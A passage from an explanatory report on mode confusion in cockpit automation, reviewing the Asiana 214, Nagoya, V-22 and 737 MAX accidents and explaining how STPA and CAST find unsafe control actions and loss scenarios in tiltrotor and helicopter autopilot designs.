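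Other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the system in similar ways, and an informal habit at the airline may have helped hide the misunderstanding. On some approaches, pilots turned off both flight directors, which display guidance on the main screens, and then turned one back on. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors returns the autothrottle to speed mode. Boeing's manuals did not mention the technique. A pilot who used it could have seen the autothrottle start controlling speed again after he had overridden it, without knowing why. This explanation of how the misunderstanding persisted is a guess, but the mechanism was relevant on flight 214. The trainee called for his flight director to be turned off, but one flight director was always on, so the switches never restored speed control.

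Even a pilot who looked at the annunciator might have drawn the wrong conclusion, because it had also shown HOLD minutes earlier, while the speed was under control. To recognise the danger, the trainee had to consider the autothrottle's mode together with the fact that the autopilot was now off. According to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, he had only 24 seconds to act after the aircraft fell below its target speed.

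According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, the instructor most likely missed the mode change because he was watching for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further. At 500 feet, where crews decide whether an approach is stable, the speed was right and the lights beside the runway showed the aircraft only slightly high. The idle thrust and the descent rate of 1,200 feet per minute each required a go-around, but the correct speed was easier to notice than the signs that it would soon be too low.

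Asiana and Boeing disagreed over how much the design mattered. Asiana conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed, but blamed the autothrottle and a low-speed alert that came too late. It also pointed out that US and European officials had raised similar concerns with Boeing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). Boeing replied that "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, had alerted the crew (AIN, 2014). Both companies had a lot at stake, but their claims are compatible. The cues were there, but several looked normal to a crew who believed the autothrottle was working, since a pilot expects to see the levers at idle while the autothrottle slows the aircraft down.

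The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four probable causes, all of them things the crew did or failed to do, including the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". It lists the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as a contributing factor. A CAST analysis would give these more prominence, because each is a reason why the crew's actions seemed right to them. It would find much the same facts, since the NTSB had already interviewed other pilots, examined the training and identified the false belief without using CAST. The method's advantage is that it requires an analyst to look for such reasons, and to do so as thoroughly for Boeing and Asiana as for the pilots.

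### Nagoya: two controllers pulling in opposite directions

In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good weather with the first officer flying by hand. Learmount reports in *Flight International* that the crew accidentally activated go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from the runway. Their later actions suggest they did not realise this. They reduced the power by hand and then engaged the autopilot, which began to raise the nose for the climb. The pilots pushed hard on the control column to keep the nose down.

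A hard push would have disconnected the autopilot in any mode except go-around. The pilots' push moved the elevators to lower the nose, while the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached, to raise it. By the time the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser was so far out of position that the elevators could not overcome it, and the pilots did not use the manual trim to move it back. An automatic anti-stall function then added engine power, which pushed the nose up further, to 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

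Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had required the exception for go-around mode as a condition of certification. They reasoned that a crew might need to abandon an automatic landing at the last moment in dense fog, with their hands off the controls. Nobody should then be able to interfere with the autopilot by accident, so only the disconnect switch should turn it off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disagreed, and had allowed pilots to disconnect the autopilot by applying force to the controls on aircraft for which it led certification.

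The European rule was sensible for an automatic landing, but it assumed that the crew knew they were in go-around mode. A pilot who does not know this will push on the column as she would in any other mode, and make matters worse. Learmount thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the push had disconnected the autopilot. The European authorities dropped the requirement in March 1996 because of the findings.

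### New River: a remedy that made the fault worse

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors point upwards for takeoff and landing and swing forward for cruising. On 11 December 2000, a US Marine Corps V-22 was returning at night to its base at New River, North Carolina. As the automatic system tilted the rotors up for landing, a hydraulic line burst. The flight control computer shut off part of a second hydraulic system to contain the leak, which left the left rotor with less hydraulic power than the right. Several warnings appeared, and the reset button for the primary flight control system lit up.

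According to Basnight's CAST analysis, one of the pilots then pressed the button, as their training and emergency procedures required. The computer flattened the pitch of the rotor blades, which reduced thrust, and then restored it. Because the left rotor had less hydraulic power, the two sides recovered at different speeds, and the aircraft swung to the left. The warnings stayed on, so the pilots kept pressing the button, nine times in all, and each press disturbed the aircraft further. The aircraft crashed about 30 seconds after the line burst, killing all four crew members.

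The pilots thought a reset would clear the fault, or at worst do nothing. The manual did not describe a reset's effect on the blades or limit how often a crew could press the button. Once the aircraft was lurching, another press must have seemed even more reasonable, since the light was still on and the aircraft was clearly not under control. The feedback could not show the pilots that the resets were causing much of the trouble.

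Basnight then asks why nobody had discovered this before the aircraft entered service. The manufacturer had not tested resets together with a hydraulic failure, and it had abandoned a test of simultaneous leaks after an actuator failed in the laboratory. The hydraulic line had burst because a bundle of wires rubbed against it. Mechanics could not see the damage without removing part of the aircraft's skin, and later inspections found the same chafing on all eight of the unit's V-22s. The hydraulic failure and the flawed reset function were both necessary for the accident as it happened. An analyst looking only for broken parts would have found the hydraulic failure, but a software tester working on an undamaged aircraft might not have recognized that the reset function was dangerous.

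### The 737 MAX: a function the crew did not know about

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together the accidents killed 346 people. In both, one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a reading that was far too high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that relied on that sensor alone, moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. If the pilot used the electric trim to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, then began again five seconds later.

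Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The company's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, the crew would quickly notice the stabiliser moving and correct it. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections and lost control of the aircraft. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidance but were wrong.

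It is debatable whether this was mode confusion. One can argue that it was, because the crew had a false belief about what a mode does. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, so when the crew retracted the flaps, they entered a state in which software could repeatedly push the nose down. They believed that manual flight with the flaps up worked differently.

The Lion Air pilots could not have mistaken MCAS for another mode, because they did not know it existed. The annunciator did not show it, so closer attention to the display would not have helped. Mode confusion describes the Ethiopian crew even less well. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how such a failure would appear and instructed crews to cut off the electric trim. The Ethiopian pilots did this, but the engines were still near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they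 could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

"Automation surprise" describes what happened to the Lion Air crew better than "mode confusion", which suggests that the important mistake was the pilots' misunderstanding. The software had a false process model because it relied on a single faulty sensor, and Boeing's safety assessment used a false model of how pilots would respond. The crew's model was incomplete because Boeing had not given them the information they needed.

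### Hindsight and the flights nobody investigates

Dekker warns in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people who were in it. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy, finds the effects of this in the wording of the Asiana report. In using terms such as "mismanaged" and "insufficient monitoring", the investigators compared the crew with a standard they chose after they knew the result. In a passage from his field guide that appears as O'Reilly's *Put Data in Context*, Dekker advises investigators to ask how the world looked to the people involved, which cues they received and when, and what they were trying to achieve.

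CAST builds these questions into its third step, but the analyst still knows which belief turned out to be false and will naturally look for signs of it. If the crew are dead, the analyst may have to infer the belief from the manual, as Basnight did for New River. That inference is reasonable because the pilots followed the manual. Basnight's list of the crew's unsafe control actions also includes an overdue night-vision qualification and a missed monthly examination on emergency procedures. Such lapses are easy to notice after a crash, but it is hard to see how correcting either would have changed the outcome, especially since the emergency procedure itself was part of the problem.

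Comparing an accident with ordinary flights can correct some of this bias. The NTSB noted that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing. The Asiana crew's decision to continue below 500 feet was therefore a common one, though it looks like an obvious error in hindsight. It was still a bad decision, but we learn little from it about how this crew differed from others.

Investigators rarely know how likely a particular mode confusion is to cause an accident. That probability is *a*/(*a* + *c*), where *a* is the number of flights on which the confusion ended in an accident and *c* is the number on which the crew or someone else caught it in time. Accident reports supply *a*, but nobody knows *c*. The FAA's review of cockpit automation, which it began after the Nagoya accident, described 24 accidents and serious incidents, 13 involving Airbus aircraft and six involving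 Boeing aircraft. These numbers cannot show which company's automation was more confusing, because they leave out how much each type flew and how often its crews recovered.

Some of the missing flights appear in incident reports. Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing 757 captain whose first officer descended in flight level change mode in 2007. The mode did not protect the altitude restrictions on the approach, and the aircraft was about 600 feet below one of them when the captain told the first officer to pull up. On 4 March 2024, a TUI Boeing 737-800 took off from Bristol, England, with its autothrottle disengaged. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that it had disengaged as the crew selected takeoff mode. The pilots then set the thrust by hand to 84.5 per cent of full fan speed instead of the required 92.8, and neither noticed the shortfall. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway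 at about 10 feet, but the mistake would have been far less conspicuous on a much longer runway.

The Lion Air aircraft provides a rare direct comparison because it had the same sensor fault on its previous flight. A different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The captain did not mention the stall warning or the use of the cut-off switches in the maintenance log. Investigators would probably never have examined the flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next day.

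Airlines could look for similar events in routine flight data. The data can show, for instance, that a 777's speed fell below the target while the autothrottle was in HOLD and that the pilot then added power, but not whether the pilot had expected the autothrottle to add it.

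## Modelling pilot and automation and finding unsafe control actions

Engineers designing a new aircraft can work out which commands would be dangerous, and when, before there are any accidents or flight data to study. Basnight did this for a tiltrotor with two rotors and a fixed wing, similar in layout to the V-22 but not tied to a finished design. She was looking for ways mode confusion could arise, and there are many in a tiltrotor.

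The rotors sit on tilting pylons. The aircraft flies as a helicopter when the pylons are upright, at about 90 degrees, and as an aeroplane when they are level, at 0 degrees. In between, it is in conversion and has the full benefit of neither vertical lift nor forward thrust. Only some pylon angles are safe at any given airspeed. Engineers call this range the conversion corridor, and outside it the wing can stall or the aircraft can exceed its torque limits. A function called the autopylon tilts the pylons automatically, using the airspeed and the pilot's control inputs.

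### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst begins an STPA by deciding what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, advise including the parts that the designers can control. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the system includes the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city. Basnight included the aircraft and its operators, whether they fly it from on board or remotely.

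She then listed four losses: loss of life or serious injury, loss of or damage to the aircraft, loss of the mission, and loss of reputation. Her five main hazards are states of the aircraft that could lead to them:

- H-1: The aircraft is uncontrollable.
- H-2: The aircraft cannot stay airborne, for example because its centre of gravity is out of balance (H-2.1) or it has lost too much lift (H-2.2).
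- H-3: The aircraft's structure is no longer intact.
- H-4: The aircraft is too close to other aircraft, terrain or objects.
- H-5: The aircraft cannot carry out its mission.

A hazard must be a condition of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something the designers never want to happen. "Aircraft in flight" meets the first two requirements, since a flying aircraft can crash, but it fails the third because aircraft are designed to fly.

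Analysts link each hazard to the losses it could cause, partly so that they can rank their results later. The links in Basnight's list would not help much with ranking, because H-1 to H-4 each lead to all four losses. The exception is H-5, which threatens the mission and the reputation but not lives or the aircraft.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. H-4, for example, becomes a requirement that the aircraft keep its distance from outside objects. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint for when prevention fails, such as a requirement to detect that aircraft have come too close and prevent a collision. They advise against naming a device at this stage, because an engineer who writes "install a collision warning system" may stop looking for better solutions. Basnight's constraints are all preventive.

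### Drawing the control structure

Basnight's simplest diagram puts the pilot at the top, the flight control computer in the middle, and the rotors and control surfaces at the bottom. The aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning no cables or rods connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces, so all her flying commands pass through the computer. A downward arrow means only that the designers provided a way to send a command. The command may still get lost, or the recipient may ignore it.

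*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to this problem, and Basnight reproduces its general diagram. In the diagram, feedback travels up to the human by two routes, from the automation and directly from the process the automation controls. A pilot can therefore learn about a mode change from a display or from the way the aircraft moves.

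The analyst also has to decide how much detail to draw. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with as little as one controller, one command and one controlled process. Two or three pilots can share a box labelled "flight crew", and a single "climb" command can stand for many lever movements. Basnight drew her structure twice, first in outline and then in more detail, and kept only the subsystems she needed to study what makes a tiltrotor unusual.

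Drawing several people as one box in the control structure hides any misunderstanding between them. On a tiltrotor with two pilots, each may have her own flight director, but only one flight director at a time can send commands to the computer. The analyst has to draw the pilots separately to find out what happens when one of them wrongly thinks her flight director is the active one.

The analyst works out what feedback the diagram needs by listing each controller's responsibilities, the information needed to carry them out, and the source of that information. An anti-skid brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skids. The autopylon has to match the pylon angle to the aircraft's speed, so it needs an airspeed sensor. This step also reveals a possible problem, because an aircraft hovering in a strong headwind has high airspeed but is stationary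 over the ground.

### Beliefs beside each command

Before looking for unsafe commands, Basnight made a table of the main commands and wrote beside each one the beliefs that go with it. The entries for thrust and rotor speed show why this is useful:

| Flight mode | What thrust controls | Rotor speed |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | Height | Higher, to produce lift |
| Conversion | Height and airspeed | Changing between the two |
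| Aeroplane | Airspeed | Lower, for more efficient handling |

Suppose a pilot reduces thrust to slow down. This slows the aircraft in aeroplane mode but makes it sink in helicopter mode. Whether the command is safe depends on the position of the pylons, which the pilot may be wrong about.

Old habits can also mislead a pilot who knows which mode she is in. Helicopter pilots climb by pulling up a lever called the collective, but in a tiltrotor in helicopter mode, they climb by pushing the thrust lever forward. Pilots call the resulting mistakes "collective dyslexia".

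The same stick movement can also have different effects, because software rules called control laws determine how the computer interprets it. When a pilot tilts the aircraft to one side and then centres the stick, the aircraft returns to level under one kind of control law. Under another, it stops rolling but stays tilted and keeps drifting until she moves the stick the other way.

In the computer's process model, which has its own table, rising airspeed is a sign that the pylons should tilt forward and falling airspeed is a sign that they should come up. Programmers built in these assumptions, which can be as wrong as a pilot's beliefs.

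### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The analyst now takes each command and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. These examples come from Basnight's tables:

1. The controller does not give the command. The computer fails to tilt the pylons when the aircraft reaches the speed for it.
2. The controller gives the command. The computer tilts the pylons forward while the aircraft is hovering.
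3. The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The pilot increases thrust before bringing the pylons up.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or continues it too long. The computer stops tilting the pylons partway between the helicopter and aeroplane positions.

Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as "provably complete". They count a command that is too large, too small or in the wrong direction as a version of the second category. The claim of completeness is reasonable for the ways of giving a command, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make a command dangerous.

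An unsafe control action always has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, gives an example from a car: "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving [H-1]". The computer is the source, "provides" is the type, shifting to park is the command, and [H-1] is the link to a hazard. The context is that the vehicle is moving, which makes the command unsafe when it would be harmless in a stationary car.

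Basnight's row for engaging the autopylon contains six unsafe control actions, set out here vertically and slightly reworded. "PI" stands for pilot.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | PI-UCA-1: The pilot does not engage the autopylon when a landing has become unachievable. | H-2.2, H-4 |
| Given | PI-UCA-2: The pilot engages the autopylon when the airspeed is already too low to make the pylons tilt. | H-1, H-2, H-2.2, H-4 |
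| Given | PI-UCA-3: The pilot engages the autopylon when the engines cannot produce enough power for adequate lift in helicopter mode. | H-1, H-2, H-2.2, H-4 |
| Too late | PI-UCA-4: The pilot does not engage the autopylon before the aircraft slows to a stall from which it cannot recover. | H-1, H-2, H-2.2, H-4 |
| Applied too long | PI-UCA-5: The pilot leaves the autopylon engaged after the mission or flight path has changed. | H-4, H-5 |
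| Stopped too soon | PI-UCA-6: The pilot turns the autopylon off before the pylons have made the planned move. | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-5 |

A pilot arguably engages the autopilot with a single action, so the command has no duration. "Engage" and "disengage" would then need separate rows, and PI-UCA-5 would become a disengagement that came too late. Leveson and Thomas use a braking example to show that both ways of writing the table find the same problems.

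### From an unsafe control action to a constraint

An analyst can restate an unsafe control action as a requirement, just as she does a hazard. PI-UCA-4 becomes the requirement that the pilot must engage the autopylon before the airspeed falls below *X* knots. The engineers have to supply *X*, which will depend on the pylon angle and the aircraft's weight. A busy pilot may not comply, so the designers also have to decide whether to warn her or have the computer act for her.

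Comparing the constraints can reveal conflicts. The constraint from PI-UCA-1 requires the pilot to engage the autopylon when she cannot complete a landing. The constraint from PI-UCA-3 forbids her to engage it when the engines cannot produce enough power for adequate lift in helicopter mode. Both may apply if she abandons a landing because an engine has failed. Basnight does not discuss this conflict. An engineer could resolve it, for example, by stating the airspeed and pylon angle at which each constraint holds.

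### How much the tables cover

Basnight's tables contain 18 unsafe control actions for the pilot and 11 for the computer. Of these 29, ten are commands given in the wrong circumstances, five are commands withheld, seven have the wrong timing and seven have the wrong duration. These proportions support few conclusions because they depend on how the analyst sorts the entries. For example, four of the seven timing entries describe something the pilot or computer fails to do in time, so the analyst could have classed them as commands withheld.

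The total is also small compared with the number of possible contexts. The aircraft has three flight modes, its autopylon may be off, armed or engaged, and Basnight describes three control laws. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations for each command. With four types of unsafe control action, there are 108 possibilities per command, without counting wind or engine failures. Many will be harmless or impossible, but an analyst is unlikely to think of all the others unaided.

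Basnight says that her analysis is not exhaustive. For example, her table of beliefs includes the pilot's command to raise or lower rotor speed, but none of her tables of unsafe control actions covers it. An obvious entry would be that the pilot reduces rotor speed in helicopter mode, which could make the aircraft lose lift (H-2.2).

### A helicopter autopilot

Thomas, Rose and Cummins (2024) presented a smaller analysis, of a helicopter autopilot, at an MIT workshop. Rodrigo Rose was a colleague of Thomas's at MIT, and David Cummins was from the helicopter manufacturer Bell Textron. The analysis covered two losses, harm to the occupants and damage to the aircraft, and two hazards, that the aircraft is uncontrollable and that it is too close to terrain or other objects.

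They concentrated on airspeed hold, a mode that keeps the helicopter at a chosen speed partly by raising or lowering the nose. The control structure raised questions before they had listed any unsafe commands. Would the autopilot disengage the mode when the crew moved the controls? Could its commands conflict with theirs at a critical time? They went on to write five unsafe control actions:

- The autopilot gives pitch commands that conflict with the crew's manual inputs.
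- The autopilot does not disengage airspeed hold when the crew try to overcome it.
- The crew do not command enough nose-up pitch when the aircraft needs it to keep flying.
- The crew do not disengage a mode when its limits interfere with their control inputs.
- The crew enter an incorrect sensor calibration, which makes the autopilot respond unexpectedly.

The first four could all happen within a few seconds. Suppose the crew pull the stick fully back to raise the nose while airspeed hold is commanding it down. The aircraft receives the sum of the two commands, so if the crew command 10 units of nose-up pitch and the autopilot commands 4 units of nose-down, the net command is only 6 units nose-up. The crew can feel that the stick is at its limit and may conclude that they have already commanded all the pitch available.

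The design lacks feedback in both directions. The crew gets no indication that airspeed hold is opposing their inputs or that they have less control than usual. The control warning does not help, because it depends on the combined command, which the conflict reduces. The autopilot does not use the crew's stick movements to determine whether to stay in the mode.

Thomas and colleagues compared their results with the requirements that a failure-based analysis would produce, including three redundant computers, software developed to the strictest assurance level, and an autopilot runaway probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. An autopilot could meet all of these requirements and still oppose the crew's inputs, because airspeed hold would be working as designed. Three healthy computers running the same logic would all issue the same nose-down command. The STPA requirements instead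 reserve a minimum amount of pitch control for the crew and make the autopilot disengage airspeed hold, with an alert, when the crew make a large, rapid or opposing input.

Disengaging the mode in this way also carries a risk. Before the Nagoya accident, European authorities had forbidden a similar feature because they feared accidental disconnection. In STPA, the corresponding unsafe control action would be that the autopilot disengages airspeed hold when the crew still need it. Thomas and colleagues presented only a partial analysis and left that part of the table unfilled. They also did not specify how large an input would be needed to disengage the mode. That size would determine how well the design balanced the two risks.

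### Mistakes a reviewer can catch

Engineers trained in failure-based methods sometimes list hazards such as "hydraulic leak". A leak is a possible cause of a hazard, and starting from it narrows the search. On the V-22, this could have led engineers to strengthen the lines and overlook the reset button. Leveson and Thomas advise reviewers to check that each hazard describes the whole system and names no component. They also reject hazards that contain the word "unsafe", because a hazard should specify what would be unsafe. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed.

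Analysts often write unsafe control actions without stating the context. Engineers would leave out a command that was dangerous every time, so a reviewer should always be able to find the circumstances that make a command dangerous. Sometimes the analyst gives the result instead of the context, as in "provides Brake command resulting in a collision". In the helicopter analysis, the entry on sensor calibration similarly describes the autopilot's response but not the flight conditions.

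A context can also be too broad. One of Basnight's entries is that the computer provides control commands while maintaining a hover, but it must do so constantly to keep the aircraft in place. Her later use of the entry shows that she means commands that would move the aircraft out of the hover.

The context should also state what is actually true rather than what the pilot believes, even though the analyst has just written beliefs beside the commands. An analyst who begins an entry with "the pilot wrongly believes" has settled on one cause before considering others. Basnight comes close to this mistake when she writes that the pilot changes thrust "for airspeed" in helicopter mode, which describes the pilot's intention. "The pilot reduces thrust in helicopter mode while close to the ground" would allow for other causes, such as a misjudged height or an accidental movement of the lever.

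To find missing feedback, a reviewer can take each command and ask how the controller would know when to give it. If no arrow in the diagram carries that information, either the diagram omits a feedback path or the aircraft lacks one. The reviewer should also question every cell marked "not applicable". Basnight marks three of the four cells for changing the control law "not applicable", including the one for giving the command. But another of her tables mentions an alternative control law without protection against excessive engine torque, so a pilot who selected it unnecessarily would be giving a hazardous command.

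The most serious mistake in a study of mode confusion is to leave the pilot outside the system. The pilot then tends to appear only as a safeguard who will notice and correct problems. Basnight found this in a NASA hazard study of a four-rotor aircraft with a tilting wing. The study described "pilot compensation" as possible if two gearboxes on opposite wings failed, but did not examine what the pilot might misunderstand or do wrong.

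Leveson and Thomas treat people as controllers, with unsafe control actions of their own, and do not let analysts delete a dangerous command because a safeguard exists. A reviewer can therefore check that the crew has a box in the diagram and that each task the analysis gives the crew has a row in the tables. Specialists quoted in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) say regulators have long known that safety assessments neglect human factors. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, for instance, counted on the crew as a safeguard.

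## Explaining why a pilot would give an unsafe command

An unsafe control action describes what a pilot might do and when it would be dangerous, but not why she would do it. Analysts supply the reasons in the fourth step of STPA, when they write loss scenarios. They can often trace a computer's unsafe command to its software, but a pilot's reasons are harder to work out, especially in an aircraft that nobody has flown yet.

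### Why "pilot error" is not a scenario

Writing that the pilot fails to engage the autopilot "because of pilot error" only repeats the unsafe control action in a more critical tone. Basnight objects that "human error" alone gives engineers no guidance on preventing the next accident or improving a design. She argues that people respond to the system they are using, and that their errors can come from workload, distraction, conflicting displays or a wrong mental model, most of which a designer can address.

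*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, similarly argues that mode errors require both a person who loses track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. The MD-88 captain would have levelled off at 5,000 feet if turning the vertical speed wheel had not cancelled the altitude capture.

*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) quotes a stronger version from John Thomas, who calls human error "a property of the system we put them in". That goes a little too far, since people differ even in the same cockpit. In the 737-300 experiment, trainees were far more likely than experienced pilots to forget to engage a mode. Still, a manufacturer cannot choose who will fly its aircraft, so its engineers need explanations they can act on.

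An analysis that stops at the person's mistake can also hide the conditions that led to it. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, describes a nurse at a Tennessee hospital who gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. Engineers had analyzed the hazards of the computerized drug cabinet, and the nurse had years of training. But nobody had looked as closely at how a nurse who moved between departments would work with the cabinet in an understaffed unit where they had less experience.

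### What the pilot believed and why

Basic STPA required analysts to consider how conditions might lead to errors, but France, in *Engineering for humans*, her MIT thesis, found that it gave them little help in understanding why people behave as they do. She and Thomas developed an extension to fill this gap. The aim, as France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, describe it, is to understand why unsafe behaviour may seem appropriate at the time. For each unsafe control action, the analyst asks three questions:

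1. How did the person choose this action?
2. What did she believe about the system's state, including its mode, about how the system behaves, and about her surroundings?
3. How did she form those beliefs, and why did she not correct them?

Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, demonstrates this on an automated parking system that he and France studied with engineers from General Motors. The unsafe control action is that the driver does not brake when the system is parking the car and fails to react to an obstacle. The analyst first lists the facts that matter to the driver's decision and then considers how the driver could be wrong about each:

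| Belief about | What the driver believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state | The parking system is on. | It is off. |
| The system's behaviour | It is reacting properly and will brake. | It will not brake. |
| The surroundings | Nothing is in the car's path. | An obstacle is in the path. The driver may even have seen it and misjudged where the car was going. |

Next, the analyst looks for the source of each false belief. For example, a driver who briefly grabbed the steering wheel may have switched the system off without realising. A driver who still believes the car will brake by itself has no reason to press the pedal, which would explain the failure to brake.

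In a cockpit, false beliefs about the automation's state need different remedies from false beliefs about its behaviour. According to Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan. A pilot who assumes this may expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong height, and a clearer annunciator would not help her.

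Thomas analyzes the Asiana accident in a similar way, starting with the trainee captain's decision to raise the nose at low speed with the engines at idle. The trainee was following the reasonable rule of pitching up to go around in manual flight. Besides counting on the wake-up feature, he believed that the autothrottle was not in HOLD, apparently partly because he assumed that the instructor had turned off his flight director when asked. An analyst who considered only the displays would miss this source of his belief.

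France and Thomas tested the extension on scenarios from Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation gives two possible reasons why the crew did not recover: they thought the stall warnings were false, or they mistook the shaking of the airframe for a sign that they were flying too fast. Either way, they did not recognise the stall, but they would have gone wrong at different points, by rejecting a correct warning or by misreading a physical cue. A pilot who thinks she is flying too fast also has a good reason not to lower the nose, which is how she would recover from a stall. Making the warning louder might not help a crew that had already decided to ignore it.

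The extension works best for actions that people choose. It does little to explain the case of the DC-9 first officer who knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold with a wet wipe, because he was not trying to give it a command.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Analysts have usually searched for causes with a diagram of the control loop, marked with things that can go wrong, such as a delayed signal or a wrong process model. They work backward from the unsafe control action and write down whatever they can think of. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a top-down scheme that begins with a few broad scenarios and adds detail later. He illustrates it with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air:

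| Class | General form | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller behaviour | The controller gives the unsafe command although its feedback correctly shows the context. | The software shuts off the engines although the touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air. |
| 2. Feedback | The feedback does not adequately show the context. | The touchdown signal does not show that the lander is in the air. |
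| 3. Control path | The controller does not give the command, but the process receives it. | The software sends no command, but the engines receive one. |
| 4. Process behaviour | The process receives no command, but acts as if it had. | The engines receive no command, but shut down anyway. |

The real accident belonged to the feedback class. For each broad scenario, the analyst asks what could cause it, first with a failure and then without one. If the landing sensors had not failed, they must have responded to vibration as designed, so a touchdown signal in mid-air would mean that something had shaken the legs about as hard as a landing. The analyst may not know what could do that, but she can ask the engineers who designed the legs, and they would probably think of the jolt when the legs unfold.

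Thomas has written 16 templates, one for each class paired with each of the four types of unsafe control action. The analyst fills in the controller, command and context, and looks for a solution to the whole scenario. If she cannot find one, she breaks the scenario into more detailed causes. For the controller behaviour class, he suggests examining the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, interpretation of its inputs and current mode, along with any other inputs that might conflict with the correct one.

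He also applies the four types of unsafe control action to beliefs. A controller may never update a belief, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon. This extends France and Thomas's third question by letting the analyst look for a specific fault in how the pilot learned about a mode change.

The templates cover the possibilities well at the broadest level. Either the controller gave the unsafe command or it did not, and if it did, the feedback it received either showed the context adequately or did not. But the templates do not contain specific causes, so an analyst can complete all four and still overlook the cause of an accident.

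Thomas reports that the scheme has made results more consistent and less dependent on who does the analysis. He lists 14 projects since 2016, in fields including spaceflight, nuclear power and software, and says the scheme found previously overlooked scenarios in every one. This is encouraging, but analysts often find something new when they examine a design a second time, whatever method they use. Measuring consistency would require separate teams to analyze the same design and compare their results. Thomas acknowledges that the scheme takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to use.

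### Four kinds of mode

Bishop and colleagues demonstrate their mode-confusion procedure on the Boeing 777 autopilot. The analyst looks mainly for ways in which the pilot's mental model or the automation's process model could become wrong, then writes requirements to prevent this. The automation's model depends on sensors, the pilot's inputs and the automation's earlier commands. Basnight follows this approach for the tiltrotor and labels each scenario with one of four kinds of mode.

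Supervisory modes determine who is in charge when several controllers can do the same job. In one scenario, a tiltrotor with two pilots is hovering at 50 feet. One pilot arms the autopylon through her flight director and expects it to engage at 30 knots. But the computer is taking commands from the other pilot's flight director, so the autopylon never engages. The aircraft accelerates with its pylons upright, and neither pilot tilts them because both think the computer is doing it. Basnight writes that such misunderstandings are common in today's military helicopters.

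A controller operating mode is a set of behaviours that one controller follows. Basnight imagines four tiltrotors, loaded with troops, climbing steeply out of a landing zone. An engine fails on the third aircraft, and its computer enters an emergency mode that lets the remaining engine exceed its normal limits. The pilot does not realise this and demands more power to keep her place in the formation. The computer allows the demand, which it would normally have limited.

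Display modes determine what information the pilot sees. In Basnight's example, a pilot hovering in a confined space moves the aircraft sideways and then centres the stick. She expects the aircraft to level itself, but a different control law is active and the aircraft keeps drifting. The display has not made the change of control law clear. This example doesn't quite fit display modes, because the pilot is wrong about the computer's operating mode. A better example would be a pilot reading a window that can show either rate or angle of descent, when she has forgotten which she selected.

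The controlled process also has modes, such as hovering and forward flight, and the computer can be wrong about which one the aircraft is in. If a tiltrotor hovers in a strong enough headwind, the computer treats the aircraft as flying forward and starts to tilt the pylons. The pilot has not pushed the stick forward, so she does not expect the pylons to move and may not correct them in time.

### A go-around from the hover

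Another of Basnight's supervisory scenarios involves a pilot who has to abandon a landing. It assumes that the autopylon disengages when the aircraft reaches a hover or zero forward speed, and that the cockpit shows whether the autopylon is engaged. In the table, "FCC" stands for flight control computer.

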